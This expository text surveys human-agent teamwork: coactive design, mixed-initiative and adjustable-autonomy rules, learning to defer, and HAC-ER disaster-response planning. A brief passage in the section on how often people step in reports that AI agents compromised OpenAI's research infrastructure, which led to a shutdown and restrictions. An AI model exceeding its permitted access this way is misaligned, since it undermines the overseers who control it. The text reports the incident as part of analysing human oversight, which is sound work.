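### The three processes and the analysis table

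The method has three processes, which designers usually repeat several times. In the identification process, they look for possible relationships and work out the observability, predictability and directability (OPD) requirements of each. In selection and implementation, they choose mechanisms that meet those requirements. They then evaluate how each change affects the rest of the system and go back to an earlier process if it causes problems.

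The main tool for identification is the interdependence analysis table. Its left-hand columns break the job into tasks and smaller steps, as in ordinary task analysis. Next to each step, the designer lists the capacities it needs, such as sensing, knowledge, judgement or physical skill. The remaining columns list alternative ways to assign roles. In each alternative, one party performs the step and the others support it.

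The designer then gives each party a colour for each capacity. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters, which is easy to miss:

| Colour | For the performer | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must provide what the performer lacks |
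| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A green performer can do the work alone, and a green supporter offers help that the performer could do without. Orange marks a hard dependency. Yellow and green in a supporter's column mark soft dependencies, which an ordinary division of labour would probably omit because one party can already do the work.

### A worked example: inspecting a damaged building

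Suppose a drone and a remote operator have to inspect a building after an earthquake. The operator sees the building only through the drone's camera, with a short delay. The following ratings are hypothetical, and a designer would base real ones on tests.

| Step and required capacity | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position in gusts: fast flight control | Green | Red: the delay is too long | Orange: cannot react in time | Orange: must steady the flight |
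| Choose the first wall: knowledge of where people may be trapped | Orange: has a map but no local reports | Orange: must pass on the reports | Green | Green: can find the shortest route |
| Judge whether a gap is safe to enter: width and hazards | Yellow: may miss loose cables | Yellow: can spot cables | Orange: cannot measure the width by eye | Orange: must supply measurements |
| Find cracks: recognition of damage | Yellow: mistakes some shadows for cracks | Yellow: can reject false alarms | Yellow: tires and misses small cracks | Yellow: can mark likely cracks |

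In the first row, the operator cannot help the drone hold its position, so the designer should make the flight control reliable before working on anything that depends on it.

The operator is better placed to choose the first wall, having heard from residents. The drone could choose only if the operator passed on their reports. If the operator chooses, the interface needs a way to mark a wall on the map and send the drone there. It should also show the proposed route and how much battery power the trip would use, so that the operator can predict when the drone will have to turn back.

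Suppose the designer wants the drone to judge gaps with the operator's help. The operator then needs a clear picture of the gap, its measured width and the width of the drone. The drone must always stop and ask before it enters, and the operator should know in advance what it will do if no answer comes. Waiting outside is safer than Fong's default of letting the robot decide, because a wrong guess could destroy the drone. Besides yes and no, the operator needs a third option, "look from another angle", which could provide the information needed for a good answer.

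The drone and the operator are both fairly good at finding cracks, but they make different mistakes. The drone can mark likely cracks on the pictures, and the operator can dismiss the false ones and add any that the drone missed. This takes more effort than leaving the job to either one alone, so the designer has to decide whether the extra reliability is worth it.

The table is also useful after a change to the design. To save bandwidth, an engineer might have the drone send only the pictures in which it has found a crack. The drone would be just as good at finding cracks, but the operator could no longer catch the ones it missed, which was one of the reasons for having an operator.

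### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and his colleagues tried the method in 2013 in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a DARPA competition to develop disaster-response robots. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, which had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and connect a hose to a spigot and open the valve. Every task came in five versions, with details that DARPA kept secret beforehand. The organisers delayed communication by at least half a second and rewarded teams for using less bandwidth, hoping this would encourage teams to make their robots autonomous.

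The IHMC team accepted the bandwidth penalty so that its operator could take a larger part in the work. Johnson and colleagues describe how the team analysed the task of picking up the hose and chose different solutions for different steps. The operator could not help the robot balance with a half-second delay, so the team worked hard on a reliable walking program. A person could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't write software to do it. Neither the operator nor the robot could position the robot's hand with full reliability, so the team let either do it.

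The operator could view a three-dimensional model of the scene from any angle, next to the live video. To show the robot where the hose was, the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real hose's image. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose drifted too, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections over the five hose runs.

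Virtual arms showed where the robot's arms would go before they moved, and turned red if the robot could not reach the position. The operator used them for 99% of arm commands. For the other 1%, the operator used an older method that the team had kept, controlling the joints one by one. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without the older method.

The team learned most from a failed change, in which they recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it automatically. The replays failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then let the operator go through the script one step at a time and see each movement in advance. That helped, but when something went wrong, the operator could only abandon the script. The final version let the operator change, repeat or skip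 any step.

The operator used about ten scripts in each hose run, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, but the team recovered every time by retrying, adjusting or using another approach. A fully automatic script would have needed less attention but would probably have left the team with no way to recover.

The IHMC team won with 52 of 60 possible points, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, and it was not the fastest and did not use the least bandwidth. Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the team's ability to recover. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so the automatic method of engaging reverse failed. The operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way.

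This is good evidence for the design, but much weaker evidence for the method. The teams differed in their members, experience and software, and no comparable IHMC team entered without using coactive design. The walking program alone could explain some of the lead. The operator's heavy use of the virtual arms and hose shows that these features were valuable, but a team might have thought of them without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that their approach offers a repeatable procedure and criteria for judging the result. The people who reported the method's success also invented it. A fairer test would give several teams the same robot and amount of time, and teach the method to only half of them.

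### From one robot to changing groups of agents

*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) extends the argument from robots to AI in general. It recommends that developers consider teamwork when deciding which capabilities to build and how to build them, so that an intelligent system is competent at working with others. The paper makes a case for adopting the approach but doesn't provide the missing comparison.

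A human-agent collective would be a harder test than the competition, which involved one operator and one robot at a time. If any member can perform a step with support from all the others, two members require four ratings for each capacity, and ten members require a hundred. A designer can reduce the number by rating roles instead of individuals. But volunteers in the same role may have very different skills, and the designer has to make the ratings at the start, possibly before knowing who will turn up.

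Agents built on language models are harder to rate, because a designer has to know what a performer can do before choosing a colour. The IHMC team could practise one grasp until it knew how often the robot failed. A general-purpose agent receives tasks that its designer never tried, so a rating based on one task may not hold for the next. The agent may also fail to ask for help when it should. Fong's arrangement worked only because the robot asked whenever it was unsure, but the models that Shaikh and colleagues tested rarely asked unless told to. Before rating an operator as a useful supporter, a designer would have to make sure that the agent asks that operator for help.

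The table shows the different ways a team could carry out a step, but even a complete table has no rule for choosing between them when the battery is low or the operator is busy.

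## Who decides, and when control changes hands

A designer can use an interdependence table to see how a drone and its operator could help each other, but the drone still has to choose during the flight whether to go ahead, ask the operator or hold off. Researchers call a system mixed-initiative if either the person or the software can start a piece of work or take it over. An agent has adjustable autonomy if it can change how much it decides for itself. Researchers in both areas weigh the benefit of a better decision against the disruption of interrupting someone or the delay for others who are waiting.

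### Acting, asking or waiting

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that he and his colleagues at Microsoft Research added to the company's Outlook email and calendar software. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

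Where to draw these lines depends on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. Suppose a designer gives the outcomes these values:

| The agent's choice | Person has the goal | Person does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.5 |

A needless question is a small nuisance, whereas an appointment nobody wanted takes effort to undo. If p is the probability that the person has the goal, the expected value of each choice is the average of its two values, weighted by p and 1 − p:

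- Act: 1 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- Ask: 0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p
- Wait: 0 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.5p

The agent should choose the option with the highest expected value. Waiting and asking are equally good when 0.5 − 0.5p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.2 + 0.6p = 2p − 1, which gives p = 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. The agent therefore waits when p is below 0.27, asks when it is between 0.27 and 0.86, and acts when it is above 0.86.

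An agent that could not ask would start acting at a probability of 0.6. With these values, acting is 1 better than waiting if the person has the goal and 1.5 worse if they don't. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 1.5/(1.5 + 1). The same formula works for any two of the choices. An agent should therefore be surer that the person has the goal before doing something that is hard to reverse. If an unwanted action were worth −3 instead of −1, an agent that could ask would have to be about 94% sure before acting without asking.

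The thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on another task, and a person in a hurry loses more if the agent does nothing. If the person is so busy that being interrupted by any question lowers the value of asking by a further 0.4, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should go straight from waiting to acting at 0.6.

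LookOut had several ways to limit the damage from a wrong guess. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and withdrew, though it waited longer if it inferred that they probably wanted help. Horvitz found that people spent more time on long messages before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. Users could change the values or set the thresholds themselves.

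Horvitz collected this timing data from several users, but he reports no trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time. The rule also depends on accurate estimates. A program that assigns 90% confidence to judgments that are right 70% of the time will act in cases where it should have asked. Designers can also overestimate the value of asking. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people whose assistant had asked them questions spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of the faulty ones. A designer who gives asking a high value because it prevents mistakes should reduce that value to account for the mistakes that people then overlook.

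### When nobody answers

LookOut could drop an unanswered question because only its user was affected, but in a team, other people may be waiting for the answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how this problem arose with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants from around 2000. The researchers' own group at the University of Southern California used it for more than six months. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation.

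Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but if Friday asked, the user might not see the question while their colleagues waited in the meeting room.

An early version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide for itself and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which wasted the colleagues' time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. This worked better overall but led to some dramatic failures. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

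With a fixed time limit, the agent takes back control even when its guess is poor and a mistake would be serious. Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent has it, and D for a change to the team's arrangements, such as postponing a meeting to buy time. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes and then decides. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if there is still no answer. Fong's robot, which asked a yes-or-no question and made its own decision if nobody replied, followed an HA strategy.

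To compare strategies, the agent needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon each is likely to respond, and how much the team loses from delay and from changing the arrangements. The value of a decision is its quality minus the loss from waiting until it is made. A strategy's expected value is the average of this value over all the times a decision might come, weighted by their probabilities.

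Suppose a drone asks its operator whether to enter a damaged building while a ground crew waits. The operator's decision would be worth 10, and the drone's own would be worth 6. Each minute, an operator who hasn't yet answered has a 20% chance of answering. Waiting subtracts 0.1 from the decision's value in the first minute, another 0.3 in the second, another 0.5 in the third, and so on.

Each extra minute of waiting gives a 20% chance of a decision that is better by 4, an expected gain of 0.8. This is more than the loss from waiting a fourth minute (0.7) but less than the loss from waiting a fifth (0.9), so the drone should wait four minutes and then decide. This strategy, H(4)A, is worth about 7.3, compared with 6 for deciding immediately and 5.5 for waiting as long as it takes. With a busier operator, whose chance of answering is only 5% a minute, the drone should stop waiting and decide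 after one minute.

The agent has to plan the whole sequence because the value of each step depends on what follows. Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times. Each delay followed a rule it had learned correctly, but one longer delay would have been much less of a nuisance.

The later version of Friday planned with a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Over several months, it made many thousands of decisions about control, and it often passed control back and forth when a user did not respond. In separate experiments, agents acted more independently when changing the team's arrangements carried a very low or very high penalty than when the penalty was moderate.

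Scerri and colleagues say that the method consistently made sensible decisions, though they were judging their own system and were among its users. Some users also wanted a guarantee that they would always make certain decisions themselves, so the researchers let people forbid or require particular actions, whatever the calculation recommended. Such rules are useful where a mistake would be serious, because they don't depend on accurate probability estimates.

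### Learning when to defer

A program can also learn from past cases when to pass a decision to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel called this learning to defer in 2018. Earlier programs could decline to answer when they were unsure, but they gave every refusal the same penalty no matter who would take over, and that person might be even worse at that kind of case. Madras and colleagues instead trained the program to minimise the sum of its own errors on the cases it keeps, the person's errors on the cases it passes on, and an optional penalty for using the person's time.

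It is difficult to train a program directly on this total, because a small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the total stays the same whether or not the adjustment was a step in the right direction. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag addressed this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and training the program on a smoother substitute for the error count. They proved that minimising the substitute leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough program. If all errors are equally bad and the person's time is not counted, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the program's best answer is.

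Suppose a drone's software and its operator have to say whether photographs show a damaged building:

| Type of photograph | Software is right | Operator is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 90% | Software |
| Smoke | 60% | 80% | Operator |
| Badly blurred | 55% | 50% | Software |

A program that asked for help whenever it was unsure would pass on the blurred photographs too, and the results would get slightly worse.

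To learn the rule, the program needs past cases with both the correct answers and this particular person's answers. It then assumes the person will keep performing the same way. If a long shift reduces the operator's accuracy on smoky photographs from 80% to 50%, the program will keep sending those photographs to the operator, even though its own answers would now be better. It can't detect the drop unless somebody keeps checking the operator's work against the correct answers. A replacement operator with different strengths causes the same problem.

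Deferral may change how the person performs. Operators saw both easy and difficult photographs when the training data was collected, but with the finished program they see only the photographs it passes on, which may be the most tiring ones.

This makes the basic method a poor fit for a collective whose volunteers come and go. In 2024, Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues trained a system on many experts so that it could adapt to a new one from a small sample of that person's answers. Joshua Strong and colleagues reported in 2025 that such methods struggled with experts who behaved unlike those in the training data. Their own method did better on several sets of medical images. Adapting to a new person still requires some evidence of what that person can do, which a newly arrived volunteer may be unable to provide.

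The method is also harder to apply to today's language-model agents, because it was designed for separate cases with known right answers. An agent that has been writing software for two hours has to decide whether to ask about a choice that nobody has faced before.

### HAC-ER's drone controller

In all of these methods, the software works out when to hand over control. The drone controller in HAC-ER, the ORCHID project's disaster-response prototype, left much of that choice to the operators. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues describe four ways of directing the drones, with different levels of automation. An operator can steer one drone by hand, mark points on a map for it to fly to, or outline a region and have the software plan how several drones will scan it. With the most automated option,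 the operators only list the tasks, and the drones divide the work among themselves.

The operators can also change part of a plan. If they assign a drone to a task, the software keeps that assignment and rearranges the other drones around it. When a drone drops out, the software proposes a new plan that the operators can check and modify before it takes effect. The researchers considered this handover essential for people to trust the plans.

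The design has to allow for several people controlling the same drones. A tactical commander might plan to search a district with six drones, and then the pilot responsible for one of them might bring it home because of bad weather. The plan then has to change, even though no machine has failed.

In a laboratory trial, 20 pairs of university participants used the controller to search for 20 targets with six simulated drones. One person planned the flights, and the other watched the video. Each pair did four runs of up to ten minutes. They assigned the drones by hand in two runs, and in the other two the software proposed assignments that they could change. Three drones dropped out during one run of each type.

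The software made no significant difference to the number of targets found. In the runs with drop-outs, it reduced the planners' effort by an average of 32 mouse clicks, though one would expect this when software does the assigning. Pairs in those runs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the software and 2.6 without it, but the difference was statistically significant only for simple tasks that involved flying to a single point. The results with the software also varied so widely that a few pairs may account for much of the difference.

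When all the drones kept working, planners rated their workload higher with the software (35.2) than without it (28.9), but the ratings were nearly the same when drones dropped out (29.9 and 31.0). Planners seem to have found supervising the software more tiring than doing the assignments themselves when no drones dropped out. One participant watched each new allocation "just to make sure".

The planners accepted most of the software's suggestions. They made about five manual assignments per run with the software, compared with about 25 without it. Some found ways around its limits, such as sending two drones to an important area in case one dropped out. Others wanted to tell it in advance what to do if a particular drone failed, which would have been a simple transfer-of-control strategy written by the operator.

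Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that the software reduced workload and improved performance when plans had to change. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the number of targets was unchanged and the difference in workload was tiny. With each method, pairs always did the run without drop-outs first, and participants seemed to tire over time, so fatigue could explain part of the apparent effect of losing drones. The trial also does not show whether operators choose the right level of autonomy for a situation, because the researchers decided in advance when the software would be available.

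Results were somewhat more encouraging for another HAC-ER component, the planning agent for responders on the ground. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2015) found that commanders who could request plans from the agent took on a more supervisory role. Their teams completed more tasks, more efficiently, than teams without an agent. The researchers warn, however, that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if unchecked.

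### What a handover costs

A person who hands over control may stop paying attention. Ramchurn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Michael Goodrich and colleagues found that operators had less work when robots divided the tasks among themselves, but also neglected the robots. The HAC-ER trial had a related problem. The planner and the video operator sat at separate screens, so a planner who turned to help identify targets could no longer see the plan.

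Involving the operator more often may help, but Mary Cummings and colleagues found that operators performed worse when software prompted them to replan too frequently. A designer has to find a rate between too few requests and too many, and the right rate will probably change during the day. In principle, software could adjust the rate by measuring a person's stress or tiredness. However, Ramchurn and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper on partnerships that the software may not be able to determine why the person is stressed, so the measurement alone doesn't establish what it should do next.

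Handing control back to a person is hardest when that person has had little practice. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew struggled to fly the aircraft by hand. Ramchurn and colleagues name this difficulty as only one of the causes of the accident, so it is unclear how much lost skill contributed. Still, the accident shows that a person can be present, alert and formally in charge without being ready to take over.

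The 2021 paper discusses this crash alongside accidents in which the drivers of self-driving cars trusted the car too much. Some were asleep or watching videos and missed the emergency alerts. Their cars needed a fallback that did not depend on the driver responding. The pilots of flight 447 did respond, but they needed time and information that the handover did not give them.

Scerri and colleagues' model can represent both situations. It includes the probability that a person will respond by a given time, and it lets the quality of their decision change as they learn more. A designer could therefore assume that a person will make poor decisions for the first minute after taking over. The model would then favour warning them early, while the machine can still keep things stable. But this works only if the machine can detect trouble in advance, and an autopilot that disconnects because its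 sensors have failed may be unable to give any warning.

Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that machines might depart from the plan without human input when the person cannot take over, for example because the person is unable to communicate or is busy with something more important. They propose trying out different divisions of roles and improving the machine and its controls together, but they don't give a rule for when such departures are acceptable.

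### How often people step in now

People now delegate long pieces of work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use them. By mid-August 2026, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Their success rate had generally risen since January, but they still needed a lot of steering. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

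That figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often people stepped in and the task failed anyway. It also doesn't distinguish between cases where the agent asked for help, the person spotted a mistake, and the person changed their mind about what they wanted. The difference matters to designers, because better questions would help in the first case and better monitoring of the agent in the second. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figures also come from the company that makes the agents, and they describe staff who are unusually good at using them.

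Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can assign a long task and come back when it is finished. It suggests that a researcher running several agents at once faces much the same problem as the drone operators, who had to choose which of six machines to attend to. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was only a very small part of what the agents produced.

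Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, expect the shortage of human attention to get worse, because companies can add agents much faster than they can add people to check the results. They propose separating the power to do the work from the power to accept it. (They use "HAC" for a Human-Agent Cell, a unit of people and agents that carries out work, rather than for a human-agent collective.) In their example, an online shop wants to distinguish orders that customers cancelled from orders that expired unpaid. Agents can quickly make the change throughout the software, but a person with the right authority still has to accept how it handles a payment that arrives just after an order has expired.

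Wang and Liu present this as a framework that still needs testing. If a person decides only at the end, the agent can work without interruptions, but a wrong assumption in the first ten minutes may ruin hours of work. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent would ask early whenever it has real doubts and a mistake would be hard to undo. The payment question is a good candidate for asking early, since the agent could ask it before writing any code.

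People can also take back control from many agents at once, as OpenAI did on 20 July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Training by trial and error fell sharply while the research teams adapted.

In August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its new model, Astra, and the computing power devoted to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week. The work mostly moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

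## Forming teams and dividing the work

Many times a day, an open collective has to decide which of its members should work together, such as which drone with which operator. Computer scientists call this the coalition formation problem. In its basic form, every possible group C has a value v(C), which measures how much the group would achieve. A partition places each member in exactly one group. The problem is to find the partition whose groups have the highest total value.

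A group's value depends partly on whether its members' skills complement or duplicate each other, so it can't be worked out from their individual values alone. In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, a firefighter and a medic would be more effective than two police officers at rescuing a civilian from rubble.

Suppose Asha, a medic, and Ben, a driver who knows the area, have to search a district with two drones, one with an ordinary camera and one with a thermal camera. The values below are the number of survivors each group would probably find in a morning.

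| Group size | Values |
|---|---|
| One | Asha 3; Ben 2; camera drone 1; thermal drone 1 |
| Two | Asha and Ben 6; Asha and camera drone 6; Asha and thermal drone 7; Ben and camera drone 4; Ben and thermal drone 6; both drones 2 |
| Three | Everyone except the thermal drone 9; except the camera drone 9; except Ben 8; except Asha 7 |
| Four | Everyone 10 |

The best partition pairs Asha with the camera drone and Ben with the thermal drone, for a total of 6 + 6 = 12. A coordinator who starts with the best pair, Asha and the thermal drone, leaves Ben with the camera drone, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. No other partition scores more than 10.

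There are 15 ways to partition four members. A fifth member could join any of the groups in any of these partitions, or work alone, which makes 52. The number then grows very quickly:

| Members | Possible groups | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |

Software can find the best partition without checking every one by working out the best way to divide each small set of members and reusing the answers for larger sets. This takes roughly 3ⁿ steps for n members. A computer can manage the 3.5 billion or so steps for 20 members, but 30 members take about 206 trillion. With 30 members, somebody would also have to supply a value for each of more than a billion possible groups, and in a disaster zone people may not know how well Ben works with even one drone.

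Rules about the work can greatly reduce the number of ways to form teams. Eight responders can be divided into teams of any size in 4,140 ways, but in only 105 ways if they all have to work in pairs.

### Coordinating by passing messages

Jennings and colleagues argue that central control is impossible in a large collective that keeps changing. They favour methods in which each member exchanges messages only with the few others whose choices affect its own. The drones in *HAC-ER* used one of these methods, max-sum, which looks for the combination of choices with the highest total value across many small tables.

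Suppose drones A, B and C each have to photograph either the north or the south of their own district. A's district borders B's, and B's borders C's. The value of each drone's choice depends on its neighbour's, because overlapping pictures waste effort:

| Choices, in alphabetical order of the drones | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| North, north | 1 | 2 |
| North, south | 5 | 6 |
| South, north | 4 | 3 |
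| South, south | 2 | 1 |

The drones can find the best combination in four steps:

1. A works out the best value it could reach with B for each choice B might make. This is 4 if B goes north and 5 if B goes south. A sends these two numbers to B.
2. C does the same and sends B the numbers 6 for north and 3 for south.
3. B adds them up. North is worth 4 + 6 = 10 and south is worth 5 + 3 = 8, so B goes north.
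4. B sends C's numbers to A, and A's numbers to C. Each can now work out the best total for its own options. For both A and C, going south leads to a total of 10 and going north to a total of 8, so both go south.

If A and B had considered only each other, A would have gone north and B south. Because of the messages, A and B give up 1 point so that B and C can gain 3. When B replies to A, it leaves out the numbers A sent, because A would otherwise count them twice.

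A and C never communicate, and no drone needs to know the whole problem. This works because the interactions are sparse: each member's choice directly affects only a few others. A line of 20 such drones has more than a million combinations of choices, but the 19 tables between neighbours contain only 76 values. If the value of the work depended on all 20 choices together, the drones would need a single table with more than a million entries.

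Max-sum finds the best answer when the links between members form a line or a branching tree. If A's district also bordered C's, the links would form a loop, and a drone's own numbers could come back to it as if they were new information. The messages might then never settle, or settle on a poor choice. In 2011, Alex Rogers and colleagues published a version that ignores enough of the less important links to remove all loops, and calculates how far its answer could fall short of the best one.

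People are harder to include in this exchange because responders won't fill in a table with a value for every combination of their own and their neighbours' choices.

### What people add to the problem

Much of the earlier research on disaster planning assumed that people carry out the tasks they are given, as drones normally do. Researchers often tested their methods in RoboCupRescue, a simulator in which software plays emergency responders who understand every message and follow every instruction perfectly. Ramchurn and colleagues object that real responders may misunderstand a plan, belong to a different agency or be tired. They also note that soldiers and firefighters may be trained to obey orders, but medics and transport providers often are not.

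The value of a group changes during the day as its members get tired. In the example above, Asha belongs to eight of the 15 possible groups, so if she slows down after a morning of digging, all eight values are out of date. The software may not detect this until she starts missing deadlines.

A refusal can affect people who had no objection. Suppose Ben won't work with the thermal drone. The best remaining partition swaps the two drones and scores 11, so Asha also gets a new partner. Keeping her with the camera drone would score only 9, because Ben and the thermal drone would have to work separately. An algorithm that maximises the total will always choose the swap, even though people tend to prefer stable teams. A designer could subtract a penalty for each partnership a plan breaks up, but would have to decide how large that penalty should be, measured in survivors.

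Jennings and colleagues also ask how people would feel about working in several teams at once. The basic form of the problem cannot represent this, because it puts each member in exactly one group.

### A planner that prepares for refusals

HAC-ER's planner for responders on the ground was designed to handle refusals. The researchers tried it in AtomicOrchid, a mixed-reality game in which players with smartphones run around outdoors to save targets from a virtual radioactive cloud. Each player is a medic, a soldier, a firefighter or a transporter, and each target needs a particular pair of roles. For example, a soldier and a transporter can carry fuel to safety. Players therefore have to keep finding new partners as they finish jobs.

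The planner treats the game as a multi-agent Markov decision process (MMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the multi-agent version, each action combines one action for every responder. The state includes the responders' positions and health, the targets still to be rescued, and the cloud.

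A solution specifies the best joint action in every state. The value V of a state s satisfies this equation:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here, a is a joint action, R is its immediate reward and P is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum covers all possible next states. The last term makes the planner look ahead. Collecting a nearby target might be a mistake if it takes the only free medic to the wrong side of the cloud.

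Finding an exact solution is infeasible even for a small team, because eight players with five options each have 390,625 joint actions in every state. The planner therefore uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current situation, simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising choices. The planner first decides who should do which task and then plans the routes. A separate model uses radiation readings from sensors to predict where the cloud will go, and its predictions are less certain when the wind is gusty.

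Unlike max-sum, this planner is centralised. Headquarters collects all the information and sends each player an assignment. Ramchurn and colleagues considered models in which responders decide for themselves using local information, but existing algorithms could solve only very small problems. So the researchers used central control for the human part of HAC-ER, although they thought a large collective would have to do without it.

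Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015), in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response*, explain that refusals need special treatment because recomputing the plan after each one is inefficient and people may reject the new plan too. Each recomputation must also cover the whole team, because a refusal leaves the other member of the pair without a partner.

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the planner prepares for refusals in two passes. It first computes the best plan as if everyone will accept, then uses the result to prepare an alternative for every combination of refusals. With eight players, there are 255 such combinations. When someone refuses, the planner can switch to the matching alternative almost immediately.

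This saves time, but a refusal seems to give the planner very little information. The planner chooses the alternative based on who refused, not why, so it treats a player who has found a blocked road the same as one who needs a rest. A blocked road affects anyone sent that way, while a tired player will probably turn down the next task too. A button for each common reason would help the planner distinguish these cases, but it would give a running player one more thing to press.

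### The AtomicOrchid trials

The researchers developed the game in three versions, starting with one that had no planner. They ran two sessions of this version on a university campus, in an area 400 metres square with 16 targets and two drop-off zones. Each game lasted 30 minutes. Two or three coordinators at headquarters could see the whole cloud on a map and exchange text messages with the players, who could see only the radiation reading where they stood.

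The players mostly planned by talking to whoever was nearby. Headquarters successfully warned them about the cloud but had little direct influence on what they did. Players also struggled to explain over the phone which target they meant or which way they were going, even though everyone's map showed the same targets.

In the next version, the planner sent tasks straight to the players' phones. Fischer and colleagues call this an on-the-loop arrangement, because the people at headquarters watch and step in only when they think it necessary. Players discussed the instructions with the people around them and could reject a task on their phones. Even a plan that was efficient in theory therefore depended on two players accepting it, and they might already have agreed to do something else.

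Despite the refusals, teams that could request plans still outperformed those without an agent. Ramchurn and colleagues add that the planner helped most when it could respond quickly to requests. This supports the decision to prepare alternatives in advance, but the trials compared whole systems, so they could not isolate the effect of any one feature. The researchers had also shown in simulations that their algorithm outperformed standard ones, but the simulated players did not argue with its plans.

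In the last version, the planner sent its proposals only to headquarters, where the coordinators could check and edit them before passing them on to the players. Fischer and colleagues found that the coordinators and the planner worked together successfully in most cases, with the coordinators inspecting and correcting the plans. They conclude that it may be better to have a person in the loop when unforeseen problems are likely.

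The study was not set up to test whether a human mediator performs best. The researchers analysed video and game logs to understand how people dealt with the planner. They concentrated on the players in the field in the on-the-loop trial and on headquarters in the in-the-loop trial, and they improved the design between versions. A difference in scores could therefore have come from the mediator, the better interface or the particular people who took part.

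The conclusion is still plausible, since a coordinator may know things that the planner's model leaves out. But the coordinator can become a bottleneck. If each pair takes five minutes over a task, a coordinator with four pairs has to approve an assignment about every 75 seconds. With 100 pairs, it would be every three seconds, so the coordinator could check only a sample of the plans, which is close to being on the loop again. The players also have to wait for approval while the cloud moves.

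### What a game can test

AtomicOrchid is more realistic than a simulation in some important ways. The players get out of breath, work against the clock and misunderstand each other. The game's imaginary radiation is fairly convincing because real radiation is also invisible. The researchers could also repeat a game under similar conditions, which isn't possible with a real disaster.

Ramchurn and colleagues recruited volunteers as players, though, rather than emergency responders, because access to professionals was limited or expensive. HAC-ER's designers did work with Rescue Global, and *HAC-ER* describes the prototype as validated by emergency responders. But advice from professionals cannot show how a fire crew would react to instructions from software to split up and work with strangers. A crew has its own chain of command, and its members may have worked together for years.

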